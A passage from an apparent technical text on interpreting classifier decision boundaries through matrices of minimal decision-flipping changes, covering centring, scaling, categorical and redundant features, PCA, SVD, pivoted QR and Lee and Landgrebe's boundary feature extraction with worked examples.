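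With more than two classes, pooling flips from different pairs of classes can make straight boundaries look curved. A linear classifier with three classes, no offsets, and weight vectors $(2, 0)$, $(-1, \sqrt{3})$ and $(-1, -\sqrt{3})$ has flips along $(3, -\sqrt{3})$, $(3, \sqrt{3})$ and $(0, 2\sqrt{3})$, one direction for each pair of classes. A matrix with one flip of each kind, all of equal length, has two equal singular values, so no direction dominates. Lee and Landgrebe's circular boundary gave the same result, but here each pair of classes has a straight boundary, and its flips alone form a matrix of rank one.

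Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, make an empirical case for looking at each pair of classes. They used sensor-glove recordings of six hand movements, such as moving a clothes peg or turning a cube, and trained separate two-class networks for each of the 15 pairs. They then tried to edit three typical recordings from each class into the other class, using four methods and making 900 attempts per pair. In their graph, each class is a node, and the weight of the edge between two classes is the share of attempts that succeeded.

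That share was 8% between moving the peg and touching the fingertips, and 56% between touching the fingertips and turning a small cube clockwise, although the networks separated the two pairs about equally well, with accuracies of 98.5% and 98.0%. Across all 15 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of successful edits was −0.37 (p = 0.18). Zaidi and colleagues describe a clear trend in which the easiest classes to separate are the hardest to edit into each other, but these results, from 15 pairs in one dataset, are also compatible with no relation.

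The graph is also limited as evidence about flip matrices, because its edges count successful edits without recording their directions and combine edits from A to B with edits from B to A. It therefore supports checking each pair separately, but it doesn't show that the flips point in different directions.

The success rates show a practical problem with pooling. A matrix of the successful edits would have about 70 rows for the peg and fingertip pair and about 500 for the fingertip and small cube pair, so the second pair would have far more influence. The mix of edits would also differ. Two of the methods splice in pieces of real recordings from the other class, while the other two are gradient-based and often produce movements unlike any in the data. By the reported rates, gradient-based edits would make up almost nine tenths of the first pair's rows but only about a seventh of the second's.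 Differences between the pairs could then come from the editing method instead of the classifier.

The proportions of social groups among the examples also matter. Yousefzadeh examined people in the Adult data whose native country was Mexico. For 40% of the women, the closest flip point was male, while fewer than 1% of the men had a female one. Because 77% of the group were men, a change from female to male appears in only about 9% of the group's flips. Being female still had one of the most negative loadings in the first component of the group's flips to high income, but the men's rows could obscure a weaker pattern.

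Even for the same network, a matrix of mistakes can also yield different dominant features from a matrix of other flips. In Yousefzadeh's thesis, the largest positive loadings for flips from low to high income in the Adult data were on having a master's degree, capital gains and a private-sector job. For the training mistakes, the largest were on having the United States as native country, being a wife and having capital gains.

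A matrix can't have a higher rank than its number of rows, so a matrix built only from mistakes, which are usually few, will usually have a low rank. For the network that classifies ships and aeroplanes, Yousefzadeh reports ranks of 162 and 170 for the two sets of misclassified images, out of 2,304 features, and concludes that a small subset of features is enough to investigate the mistakes. The network made no training mistakes and classified 84.2% of the 2,000 test images correctly, which leaves about 316 mistakes. The two ranks add up to 332, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent, but they are close enough to suggest that the low ranks mostly reflect how few mistakes there were.

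### Subtracting the average flip

Centring can change which feature comes first. Suppose four inputs have the flips

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 2 & -0.5 \\ 2 & 0.5 \\ 2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without centring, the squared entries add up to 16 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. The first direction is (1, 0), and it accounts for 16/17 of the total, or 94%. Centring subtracts the average row, (2, 0), which leaves zeros in the first column. Only feature 2 varies, so the first component becomes (0, 1) and accounts for all of the variance.

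Both results are correct. All four inputs need the same increase in feature 1, which the uncentred analysis finds. They differ only in feature 2, which the centred analysis finds. The general relation, for $n$ rows $r_i$ with average $\bar{r}$, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i r_i^{\top} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})(r_i - \bar{r})^{\top} + \bar{r}\,\bar{r}^{\top}.$$

SVD without centring uses the left-hand side, while PCA uses only the first term on the right. PCA therefore discards the average flip, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

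The amount that centring removes depends on which rows are in the matrix. The flips of the invented lender's three applicants have signed lengths of 8, −6 and 10 along the same line. Their squares add up to 200, and centring leaves 152. If the matrix contains only the two refused applicants, with lengths of 8 and 10, the squares add up to 164 and centring leaves only 2. The first component still has the right direction because every row lies on one line. On a curved boundary, it could instead follow fairly small sideways differences between the flips.

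An analyst studying flips that all go one way should therefore use the SVD without centring, or report the average flip next to the centred components. Without centring, however, the first direction usually lies close to the average flip, and the later directions have to be at right angles to that first direction, even if the flips differ mainly along some other line. When pooled flips nearly cancel, their average is small and the two versions give similar results.

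It is unclear whether the published flip-point results used centring. Neither the auditing procedure nor the interpretation chapter of Yousefzadeh's thesis mentions it. MATLAB's standard PCA function centres by default, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary may well have centred, but that is a guess. The omission matters because they computed several of their components, including the FICO one, from flips that all change the decision the same way. They also interpret positive and negative loadings as helping or hindering a change of decision. This makes sense for a direction that the flips share, but for a centred component it makes sense only if the flips differ mainly in length.

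### Long and short flips

Rows that keep their original lengths give more weight to examples far from the decision boundary. If the analyst divides each row by its length, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did, every example counts equally, and the matrix describes the boundary's orientation instead of how much change people need to cross it.

Some evidence suggests that distant examples should not get the most weight. Yousefzadeh trained networks on subsets of the handwritten digits, chosen by how far each image was from its closest flip point. The 9,463 images within 0.75 of a flip point gave a test accuracy of 97.9%. Random subsets of the same size averaged 96.2%, and the same number of the most distant images gave only 90.6%. The images nearest the boundary therefore seem to have the most influence on where it lies. The experiment tested the choice of training data, not flip matrices,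 but it suggests that unnormalised rows give the most weight to the examples that affect the boundary least.

Normalising also gives more weight to errors in short flips. If a solver's endpoint is off by 0.001, the direction of a flip of length 0.1 can be wrong by about 0.6 degrees, and that of a flip of length 0.01 by about 6 degrees. The shorter flip has little influence in the original matrix, but after normalisation it has the same weight as any other row.

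Centring normalised flips can also remove the classifier's dominant direction. The flips of the lender's two refused applicants both become (0.6, −0.8) when scaled to length one. Their average is the same vector, so centring leaves a matrix of zeros. When flips all go one way, normalised rows should go into an SVD without centring.

### Units

Any distance that combines different features sets how much change in one counts the same as a given change in another. Suppose the boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = c$ and an input has $x_1 + x_2 = c - 2$. The smallest change that flips its decision is (1, 1). If feature 1 is a length and an analyst records it in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values are multiplied by 10. The classifier makes the same decisions, but the same change in feature 1 now counts as ten times longer. The smallest flip, converted back to the original units, is about (0.02,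 1.98), which has the direction (0.01, 1).

A factor of 10 in the units has become a factor of 100 in the flip. For a linear classifier with weights $w_j$, dividing each feature by a scale $s_j$ before the search gives

$$r_j \propto s_j^2\, w_j \ \text{ in the original units}, \qquad \frac{r_j}{s_j} \propto s_j\, w_j \ \text{ in the scaled units}.$$

The scaled version is often easier to interpret. If $s_j$ is a feature's standard deviation, each entry is proportional to the effect of a typical difference between people in that feature. An analyst who publishes loadings needs to state which version was used.

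There are three common ways to set the scales. Range scaling divides each feature by the difference between its highest and lowest values. Standardisation divides each feature by its standard deviation. Whitening transforms the features together so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. If the features have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the smallest flip after whitening is proportional to $\Sigma w$ in the original units.

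Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes from 0 to 200 and debts from 0 to 50, with standard deviations of 20 and 10 and a correlation of 0.8. The first refused applicant then has these smallest flips, all in the original units:

| Scaling before the search | Change in income | Change in debt |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.8 | −6.4 |
| Range scaling | 12.0 | −1.0 |
| Standardisation | 9.2 | −3.1 |
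| Whitening | 16.5 | +2.4 |

All four changes bring the applicant exactly to the boundary. Range scaling makes a given change in income count as small because a few high earners widen the range. If the highest income in the data were 100 instead of 200, the range-scaled flip would be (9.2, −3.1), so one very rich applicant can alter everyone's row. Standardisation is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but is still affected by it.

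The whitened flip increases the debt, although debt counts against the applicant. In these data, people who earn more usually owe more, so whitening treats a change that raises both as short. The flip may realistically show how a refused applicant differs from an approved one, but it is misleading about which features the classifier rewards. Like the plausible counterfactuals described earlier, it depends on both the classifier and the data.

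For a linear classifier, dividing each scaled loading by its $s_j$ undoes range scaling or standardisation and recovers the weights up to a common factor. This doesn't work for a curved boundary, because the scaling also changes which boundary point is closest. The analyst then has to recompute the flips under a second scaling to see whether the components depend on the scaling.

Yousefzadeh scaled the features of the Adult data by chosen upper limits, including $200,000 for capital gains and $10,000 for capital losses, so a dollar of capital loss counts as much as 20 dollars of capital gain. In the high earner's flip described earlier, gains rose by $625 and losses fell by $40, but the change in losses is larger in scaled units (0.40 versus 0.31). Yousefzadeh calls these choices "suboptimal but illustrative" and recommends involving subject specialists when setting the distance measure.

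The breast cancer results may also depend on scaling. Yousefzadeh divided the standard-error features by their means and scaled the mean and worst-value features from 0 to 1, but does not describe scaling the ratios. A standard error divided by its mean is usually a small fraction, so even a large relative change in it counts as a small input change. The two most prominent features in flips from benign to malignant are both standard errors, as is one of the top two in flips from malignant to benign. The network may really depend on these features, but repeating the analysis with every feature on the same scale would be a simple check.

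Yousefzadeh suggests that practitioners choose the scale factors and use them both when measuring distance and when forming the data matrix. Standardisation is a reasonable starting point for numerical features when no specialist is available, but it is less suitable for categorical features.

### Categories and redundant features

With one-hot encoding, a flip that changes occupation has −1 in the old category's column and +1 in the new one's. The columns for each categorical feature therefore add up to zero in every row of $F$, which lowers the largest possible rank by one for each categorical feature. Some of any rank deficiency the auditor finds in $F$ will come from this coding rather than from the classifier.

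The coding also divides a feature's influence unevenly among its columns. Suppose 100 people's flips move them into technical support from ten other occupations, ten people from each. The squared entries sum to 100 in the technical support column and to 10 in each of the others. Technical support will then have a much larger loading in a component than the old occupations, although each flip changes the old and new occupations' columns by the same amount. Summing the squared loadings over all the occupation columns gives a fairer measure of how much occupation matters.

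Standardising the category columns makes switching to a rare category a very large step. A category that covers half the population has a standard deviation of 0.5, so switching it on is a step of 2 in standardised units. For a category that covers one person in a thousand, the step is about 32. Few flips would switch it on, and those that did would be long enough to dominate the matrix. It is simpler to use one scale for all category columns, chosen by how much a change of category should count, for instance as much as one standard deviation in a numerical feature.

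Redundant features cause more serious trouble. O'Leary and Yousefzadeh used pivoted QR to find the three columns of the FICO data most nearly dependent on the others. These were the number of months since the person last opened an account, the number of accounts ever 90 or more days overdue, and the number of credit inquiries in the last six months, excluding the last seven days. The last two are nearly the same as two other features, the number of accounts 60 or more days overdue and the number of all inquiries in the last six months.

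Removing the three columns reduced the condition number of the training data from 653 to 59. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, and it rises when some columns are close to linear combinations of others. It also depends on units. Two unrelated columns have a condition number of 100 if one is 100 times as long as the other, so part of the 653 could come from mixing months, counts and percentages.

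O'Leary and Yousefzadeh then trained similar networks with and without the three redundant features. The network with all 23 features classified 70.79% of the test records correctly, compared with 72.90% for the network with 20. The difference is about 44 people out of roughly 2,090, on one random split, so it is weak evidence that removing features helps in general. In the flips of the 23-feature network, the three most influential features were the three redundant ones. That match is more striking, because chance alone would rarely produce it.

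A small example suggests why this could happen. Suppose two features are equal in every training record. Linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (10, −9) then give the same score to every record. For an input whose score is 1 below the boundary, the smallest flip is (1, 0) under the first classifier and about (0.055, −0.050) under the second, which is less than a thirteenth as long. The second flip raises one feature and lowers the other, a combination that never occurs in the training data. O'Leary and Yousefzadeh likewise argue that redundant features leave a model more open to manipulation.

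Redundancy can also have the opposite effect. If training divides the weight equally between the two features, neither loading shows how much the classifier depends on the information they share. An analyst should therefore look at the loadings of closely related features together.

When two features are equal throughout the data and have a variance of one, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1, and the whitened flip is in the direction (1, 1) for both classifiers. This direction is useful for describing how the decision changes among realistic records, but an analyst who relied on it would miss the (10, −9) classifier's weakness.

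If the auditor is also building the model, the best time to remove redundant features is before training. Deleting their columns from $F$ afterwards doesn't help, because the shortened rows no longer reach the boundary. Someone auditing a finished model has to keep the features, but can add known relations to the search, such as that the number of inquiries without the last seven days can't exceed the total. Comparing the components with and without these relations shows how much of the classifier's apparent sensitivity depends on combinations that no real person could have. Holding features fixed also requires care. In Yousefzadeh's example, a flip that changes either income or net worth while holding the other constant might not mean much.

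## Extracting directions with PCA, singular values and pivoted QR

Decomposing a flip matrix takes a few lines of code. The output always contains as many directions as the matrix's rank allows, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep and what they show about the classifier.

### Components as eigenvectors

A flip $r_i$ reaches a signed distance $r_i \cdot v$ along a unit vector $v$. The average of the squared distances over $n$ flips is

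$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i \cdot v)^2 = v^{\top} C\, v, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i r_i^{\top}.$$

The outer product $r_i r_i^{\top}$ is a square matrix containing every product of two entries of $r_i$, so $C$ has one row and one column per feature. The diagonal of $C$ gives the average squared change in each feature, and the other entries show which features change together. PCA uses the same formula after centring the rows.

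The first component is the unit vector that makes $v^{\top} C v$ largest. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the unit length, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$C v = \lambda v .$$

So $v$ is an eigenvector of $C$, a direction that $C$ rescales without turning. Multiplying both sides of $Cv = \lambda v$ by $v^{\top}$ shows that the average squared distance along $v$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the later components follow in decreasing order of eigenvalue.

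The eigenvalues and the singular values of $F$ carry the same information, since $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/n$. The share of the matrix that component $k$ explains is

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The variance a component explains is proportional to the square of its singular value, so a component plotted at a third of the largest singular value explains only a ninth as much variance.

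### A boundary with two normals

Suppose a classifier's boundary has two flat pieces. On 75% of it the normal is (1, 0), so only feature 1 matters there. On the other 25% the normal is (0.6, 0.8), and feature 2 has more effect than feature 1. With flips scaled to length one, the average outer product is

$$C = 0.75\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

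The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - \lambda + 0.12 = 0$, which gives about 0.861 and 0.139. The first component is about (0.986, 0.169), which is 9.7 degrees from (1, 0). The second component, (−0.169, 0.986), is perpendicular to the first and 47 degrees from the nearer of the two normals.

Neither component is a normal of this boundary. The first mixes the two normals, and the second is determined only by being perpendicular to the first. An analyst who kept only the first component, with its 86% share, would conclude that feature 1 determines nearly everything, which is wrong for a quarter of the boundary.

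Keeping the lengths of the changes shifts the first component's direction between the two normals. If flips to the smaller piece are twice as long as the others, the first component turns to 32 degrees from (1, 0), closer to the smaller piece's normal than to the larger's. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe the components as the most influential directions for flipping the outputs, but a large share means a lot of squared change along a direction, which is different from the classifier being highly sensitive to it.

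### What Lee and Landgrebe proved

Lee and Landgrebe worked with normals of length one and asked which directions a classifier doesn't need. Their classifier computes $h(X)$, the negative log of the ratio between the two classes' probability densities at $X$, and chooses class 1 if $h(X)$ is below a threshold $t$. They call a direction discriminantly redundant if deleting an input's coordinate along it never changes the decision, and discriminantly informative if the deletion changes the decision for even one input.

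Lee and Landgrebe's redundancy theorem states that a direction is redundant if it is parallel to the boundary at every boundary point. Suppose $\beta$ is such a direction, but deleting the coordinate along it changes the decision for some input $X$. Then $X$ and its altered version lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so the line between them, which is parallel to $\beta$, must cross it. They conclude that $\beta$ cannot be parallel to the boundary at the crossing, which contradicts the assumption.

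That last step needs more justification, because a line can cross a curve while running parallel to it at that point, as the horizontal axis does with $y = x^3$ at zero. The theorem still holds for a smooth boundary because $\beta$ is parallel to the boundary everywhere, so a line along $\beta$ that meets the boundary stays on it instead of crossing.

Conversely, any normal is informative. Two inputs just on either side of a boundary point, separated along the normal there, have different classes. Deleting the coordinate along that normal makes the inputs identical, so they must then get the same class, and at least one of them must change class.

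To collect the normals, they define the decision boundary feature matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{K}\int_S N(X)\,N(X)^{\top}\,p(X)\,dX, \qquad K = \int_S p(X)\,dX,$$

where $S$ is the boundary, $N(X)$ the unit normal at $X$, and $p(X)$ the density of the data. Parts of the boundary where data are common therefore count for more. For any unit vector $v$, $v^{\top}\Sigma v$ is the weighted average of $(N \cdot v)^2$. It is zero only if $v$ is perpendicular to every normal that carries weight, in which case $v$ is redundant.

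It follows that the rank of $\Sigma$ is the smallest number of dimensions in which the classifier can make all the same decisions, and that the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span those dimensions. This guarantee applies to the eigenvectors as a set and doesn't establish what any one of them means. In the example with two normals, the theorem implies that both dimensions are necessary, but the original feature axes would work just as well as the eigenvectors.

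Applied to the whole boundary, the theorem rarely reduces the number of features. Lee and Landgrebe point out that when two bell-shaped classes have different covariances, the boundary is a quadratic surface and the matrix's rank usually equals the number of features. They therefore restrict the matrix to the effective decision boundary, the part inside the regions that contain most of each class (99.9% in their illustrations). If the full boundary is an ellipse but the data lie near only one side of it, the effective part may be almost straight.

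### Their procedure and experiments

In outline, they estimate the matrix as follows:

1. Classify the training samples, keep the correctly classified ones and discard outliers.
2. For each remaining sample, find the nearest sample of the other class, among those that lie close to the first sample's own class.
3. Find the point where the line between the two samples crosses the boundary.
4. Compute the unit normal at that point.
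5. Add up the normals' outer products and find the eigenvectors.

The crossing point in step 3 is generally not the closest flip point, so the line's direction would make a poor row for a flip matrix. The gradient at the crossing gives the correct normal wherever the point lies on the boundary. An analyst who plans to normalise the flips anyway could use this procedure, which needs a one-dimensional search and a gradient for each sample instead of a full optimisation. However, it doesn't give the distances to the closest flip points, and it samples the boundary in different places than they do.

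On artificial data, the eigenvalues mostly matched the known geometry. For two classes with a straight boundary, they were 576.97 and 0.03, and accuracy was 95.8% with one component, the same as with both features. Another problem had a cylindrical boundary in three features, which should need only two directions. Its eigenvalues were 234.93, 171.49 and 1.58, and accuracy was 65.0% with one component and 70.0% with two or three. An older method that relies on differences between class means reached only 60.5% with two components, because the classes had the same mean.

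When the boundary consisted of hyperbolas, the rank was two and the smaller eigenvalue was 7.6% of the total. Accuracy was 61.0% with either one component or two, so the second direction made no measurable difference even though it was informative by the definition.

The real data came from a 60-band spectrometer that measured light reflected from fields. For separating winter wheat from other crops, one component gave 93.4% accuracy on test samples, compared with 95.4% for all features. With four crop classes, eight components gave 85.1%, while eight features from each of two other methods gave 77.4% and 76.1%. Lee and Landgrebe trained and tested on the same samples in the four-class comparison, so all three figures are probably too high.

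With several classes, the method computes a matrix for each pair of classes and adds the matrices, weighting each by how common the pair's two classes are. This prevents a pair from dominating just because it has more rows, but the sum still mixes the pairs' directions.

### Nonparametric, neural-network and support-vector versions

The first version assumed Gaussian classes, for which the boundary's normal has a formula. Lee and Landgrebe (1993), in *Decision Boundary Feature Extraction for Non-Parametric Classification*, estimated the normal without that assumption by changing each feature slightly in turn and measuring the change in $h$. For classifiers that output only a decision, not a score, such as nearest-neighbour methods, they suggest finding the smallest change $\Delta x_i$ in each feature that alters the decision at a boundary point. The estimated normal then has entries proportional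 to $1/\Delta x_i$.

In one test, one class lay in the middle of the plane and the other formed two clusters on opposite sides of it. The normals to the two stretches of boundary point in opposite directions, but opposite normals have the same outer product, so both contribute to the same component. The eigenvalues were 355.0 and 6.0. One component gave 92.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for discriminant analysis, a standard method based on class means.

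Lee and Landgrebe (1993), in *Feature Extraction and Classification Algorithms for High Dimensional Data*, applied the procedure to neural networks. They set $h$ to the difference between the two output scores, computed the normals numerically, and trained a second network on the leading components. They first merged the 60 spectral bands into 17 features. The table gives accuracy on test samples when each method supplies the same number of features:

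| Classes | Features kept | Boundary normals | Discriminant analysis | PCA of the data | Merged bands | All 17 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four crop and date groups | 3 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 78.6% | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| Three mixed groups | 4 | 92.4% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 95.6% |
| Three other mixed groups | 3 | 95.6% | 90.8% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 96.7% |

The most useful comparison for flip matrices is with PCA of the data, because both methods decompose a matrix with the same algebra, but flip matrices use the classifier's boundary while PCA uses only the spread of the inputs. The gap of about 10 to 14 percentage points between them indicates that the boundary normals contain information about the classes that the inputs' main directions of variation miss. With only one or two features, discriminant analysis did best in two of the three tests. The networks were small, with a single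 hidden layer, so the results are little evidence of how many directions a modern network needs.

Later work used support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *SVM Decision Boundary Based Discriminative Subspace Induction* criticises earlier implementations of boundary analysis as slow and sensitive to sample size. It takes the normals from a support vector machine's boundary, which has a compact formula, and reports gains in speed and accuracy on one simulated and four real datasets. Zhang, Chen and Gao also take normals from such a boundary in *Discriminant analysis based on Kernelized Decision Boundary for face recognition*.

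*Principal support vector machines for linear and nonlinear sufficient dimension reduction* (2012) extends the idea to problems where the outcome may be a number. The method divides the data into slices by outcome, fits flat boundaries between slices with a support vector machine, and applies PCA to the boundaries' normals. Each row of the matrix given to PCA describes one fitted boundary instead of one example, so the method doesn't need to search for boundary points. However, a flat boundary has the same normal everywhere, so the linear form of the method can detect curvature only through differences between slices.

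### How many components to keep

On real data the eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero, so the analyst needs a cut-off. Lee and Landgrebe tried two. One keeps components until they account for 95% of the total, and the other keeps every component whose eigenvalue is more than a tenth of the largest. Their published tables show what each would have cost:

| Test | 95% rule: components, accuracy | One-tenth rule: components, accuracy | Accuracy with all features |
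|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two crop classes | 5, 95.1% | 4, 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Four crop classes | 6, 82.5% | 3, 75.8% | 88.4% |
| Nonparametric classifier | 9, 90.5% | 6, 89.8% | 90.4% |

Neither rule is dependable. Both work for the two crop classes. For the nonparametric classifier, five components gave 89.8% accuracy, so the 95% rule keeps more components than necessary. For the four crop classes, both rules keep too few. Components 7 to 9 together hold less than 3% of the total in that test but raise accuracy from 82.5% to 86.8%. Lee and Landgrebe found a nearly linear relation between the accumulated share and accuracy up to 95% of the total, and warned that it does not hold beyond that point.

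The order of the components also doesn't reliably indicate how useful they are. In the nonparametric test, the first component held 34.5% of the total and gave 57.1% accuracy. Adding the second, which held 19.3%, raised accuracy to 84.7%.

A different approach is to compare the matrix with chance, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with random unit vectors that have no preferred direction. The random vectors have to match the flips in number and dimension, because they never spread out perfectly evenly. For $n$ random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, when both numbers are large, the shares lie roughly between

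$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

With 100 flips and 20 features, the average share is 5%, but the largest is about 10% by chance. A first component with a 9% share would therefore not be evidence of a common direction. This chance level is easy to estimate by generating a few hundred random matrices and recording the largest share in each. If the flips keep their lengths, the random vectors should have the same lengths. They should also obey the same restrictions as the flips, for example that changes in the columns of one categorical feature add up to zero.

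In the nonparametric test, with 17 features and at least a thousand normals, the largest component would have a share of about 7% if the normals pointed in random directions. The first four components exceed that level, at 34.5%, 19.3%, 15.5% and 10.2%, and the fifth falls below it, at 4.8%. But the first four account for 79.4% of the total. If the rest were spread evenly over the 13 remaining dimensions, each would have about 1.6%, so the fifth component clearly stands out among them. The comparison with chance is therefore more useful for showing that the flips share some structure than for choosing the number of components. That structure may also come from the choice of units or from the solver, since either can make flips point in similar directions.

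An analyst who wants to reproduce the classifier's decisions can choose the number of components by measuring accuracy on examples held out from the decomposition.

### From the theorem to a finite sample of flips

The theorem concerns exact normals over a whole smooth boundary, while an analyst has a few hundred or thousand approximate flips. Part of it still applies, because rescaling a row by a positive factor doesn't change the space the rows span. If the flips are perpendicular to the boundary, keeping their lengths therefore changes the eigenvalues and the order of the components but not the rank. Centring, however, can lower the rank by one.

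Corners in the decision boundary, which are common in networks built from piecewise linear units, cause few problems. A corner has no single normal, but when the closest flip point is at a corner where two flat pieces meet, the flip direction is a combination of the two pieces' normals, so it adds no direction that the classifier doesn't use.

A sample that misses parts of the boundary is a bigger problem. If 1% of flips would reach a region where some feature matters, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Sampling about 300 flips lowers that chance to 5%. When the sample contains none, the feature's direction could have an eigenvalue of exactly zero without being redundant, because a zero eigenvalue shows only that none of the sampled flips used that direction.

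Errors, by contrast, raise the measured rank. Each flip that is slightly off its true direction adds a little to every dimension, until the rank reaches the number of rows or features, whichever is smaller. Even for the straight boundary in Lee and Landgrebe's artificial data, the smaller eigenvalue was 0.03 instead of zero because the classifier's estimated covariances were not exactly equal.

The components can also rotate when two eigenvalues are close. The cylinder in the artificial data is round, so in theory its first two eigenvalues are equal and any two perpendicular directions across it are equally valid. In the sample, these eigenvalues were 234.93 and 171.49, and the first component was about (0.86, −0.50, 0.01). The first two features matter equally in the data, although these loadings could suggest that the first matters more. Recomputing the components on random halves of the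 flips is a quick way to detect such rotation. If two components rotate but the plane they span stays the same, the analyst should report the plane.

Lee and Landgrebe also varied the tolerance for locating a boundary point from 0.01 to 2 times the features' average standard deviation. With three or more components, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that classification doesn't require locating the boundary precisely. It is weaker evidence about the loadings, because accuracy depends on the space the components span and would stay the same if they rotated within it.

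### Choosing original features with pivoted QR

Pivoted QR ranks the original features by working through the columns of the flip matrix:

1. Compute the length of every column, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. Choose the longest column and move it to the front.
3. From each remaining column, subtract the part that is a multiple of the chosen one.
4. Compute the lengths of what is left, and choose the longest again.
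5. Continue until the remaining columns are negligible or there are none left.

The result is $FP = QR$, where $P$ reorders the columns of $F$, $Q$ has perpendicular columns of length one, and $R$ is zero below its diagonal. The absolute value of each diagonal entry of $R$ is the remaining length of the corresponding column when it was selected.

For example, take four flips over features A, B and C:

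$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 1 \\ 4 & 4 & -1 \\ 4 & 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pivoted QR picks A first because its column is the longest, with length 8 against 7.1 for B and 2 for C. Most of B is a multiple of A, and subtracting that part leaves (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which has length 1. C is orthogonal to A, so it keeps its length of 2. The order is therefore A, C, B, although B changes far more than C in every flip. The SVD without centring gives a first component of (0.75, 0.66, 0), which accounts for 96% of the sum of squared singular values, and a second component consisting of C alone.

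Yousefzadeh describes two ways to read the numerical rank from $R$. The rank can be the size of the largest leading block that still has a small condition number, or the smallest number of leading columns that leaves only a small remainder. In the example, a cut-off of 1.5 on the remainder gives a rank of two.

A feature comes late in this order when its changes are small or predictable from those of the features already chosen, so the classifier can still rely on a feature that comes late. In the invented lender's three flips, the change in income is always −0.75 times the change in debt. Pivoted QR chooses debt first because its column is longer, and nothing remains of income's column once the part predictable from debt is removed. An auditor who concluded that income is unimportant would be wrong, because the classifier gives it a weight of 3, compared with 4 for debt. The original column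 lengths are safer for finding the least influential features, which is part of the auditing procedure's fourth step.

The order can also be unstable when features overlap. If the changes in B were 15% larger, B would come first and A last, though the first component would move only slightly, to (0.70, 0.71, 0).

Pivoted QR is better when the auditor needs a short list of features, such as to decide which measurements to investigate or which columns repeat one another. Components are better when proportions and signs matter, as they do for a lender that weighs income against debt, and for images, where an individual pixel means little. Using both on the same matrix takes very little computation, and a feature that has a large loading but comes late in the QR order is probably changing together with another.

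### Gradients at the data instead of the boundary

A similar matrix can be computed without finding the boundary. In the same report as the neural-network tests, Lee and Landgrebe define a discriminant feature matrix with the same formula as before, except that it averages over the data and uses the direction of the gradient of $h$ at each data point. This takes one gradient per example and no search. Other analysts keep the gradients' lengths, which makes the matrix an average gradient outer product and gives the most weight to inputs where the score changes quickly.

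The two kinds of matrix answer different questions. A direction with a zero eigenvalue in the gradient matrix has no effect on the score, whereas one with a zero eigenvalue in the boundary matrix has no effect on the decision. Suppose that

$$h(x) = x_1\,(1 + x_2^2)$$

and the classifier decides by the sign of $h$. Only $x_1$ affects the sign, the boundary is the line $x_1 = 0$, and every normal is (1, 0). But the gradient is $(1 + x_2^2,\ 2x_1x_2)$, which at the point (1, 1) is (2, 2). Judged by gradients at the data, the two features look equally important there, although changing $x_2$ can never alter a decision.

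Lee and Landgrebe therefore expect the boundary matrix to need fewer components when the boundary is easy to locate, and recommend the gradient matrix when finding it is difficult or slow. In neural networks, as described earlier, the gradient at an input can also differ widely from the direction of the smallest change that flips its classification, especially far from the boundary. Gradients at the data are reasonable for a first pass over a large dataset, and are the right tool if people use the score itself. For explaining decisions, reaching the boundary is usually worth the extra computation.

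## Nonlinear summaries and flips in a learned latent space

Every component so far has been a straight direction in the input features. Straight directions summarise flips well when most flips lie near a few lines, but they may summarise them poorly when the decision boundary is curved. The analyst can then fit a nonlinear summary to the flips, or switch to coordinates in which straight directions work better. A trained network can provide such coordinates.

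### A circular boundary

Suppose a classifier accepts every input within a distance $R$ of the origin and rejects all others. An input at distance $\rho$ and angle $\theta$ has the flip

$$r = (R - \rho)\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),$$

which points outward from inputs inside the circle and inward from inputs outside it. If the inputs at each distance are evenly spread over all angles, PCA finds no dominant direction, as in Lee and Landgrebe's example of a circle. Yet the decision depends on a single number, the distance from the origin.

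No other decomposition of the same matrix would find that number, because the flips alone don't contain it. If eight inputs are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the boundary is at $R = 2$, their flips are eight vectors of length 1, pointing 45 degrees apart. Moving the inputs to radius 4 and the boundary to $R = 5$ gives the same flips. So does moving the inputs to radius 3 and keeping the boundary at $R = 2$, except that the rows are in a different order. The rows differ only in angle, which has no effect on the decision.

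To recover the radius, the analyst has to pair each flip with its input. Adding the two gives the flip point, which is always at distance $R$ from the origin. A more general approach is to choose some nonlinear functions of the features and record how they change between each input and its flip point. With the functions $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $\sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2$, each row becomes

$$(R^2 - \rho^2)\,\big(\cos^2\theta,\ \sin^2\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\cos\theta\sin\theta\big).$$

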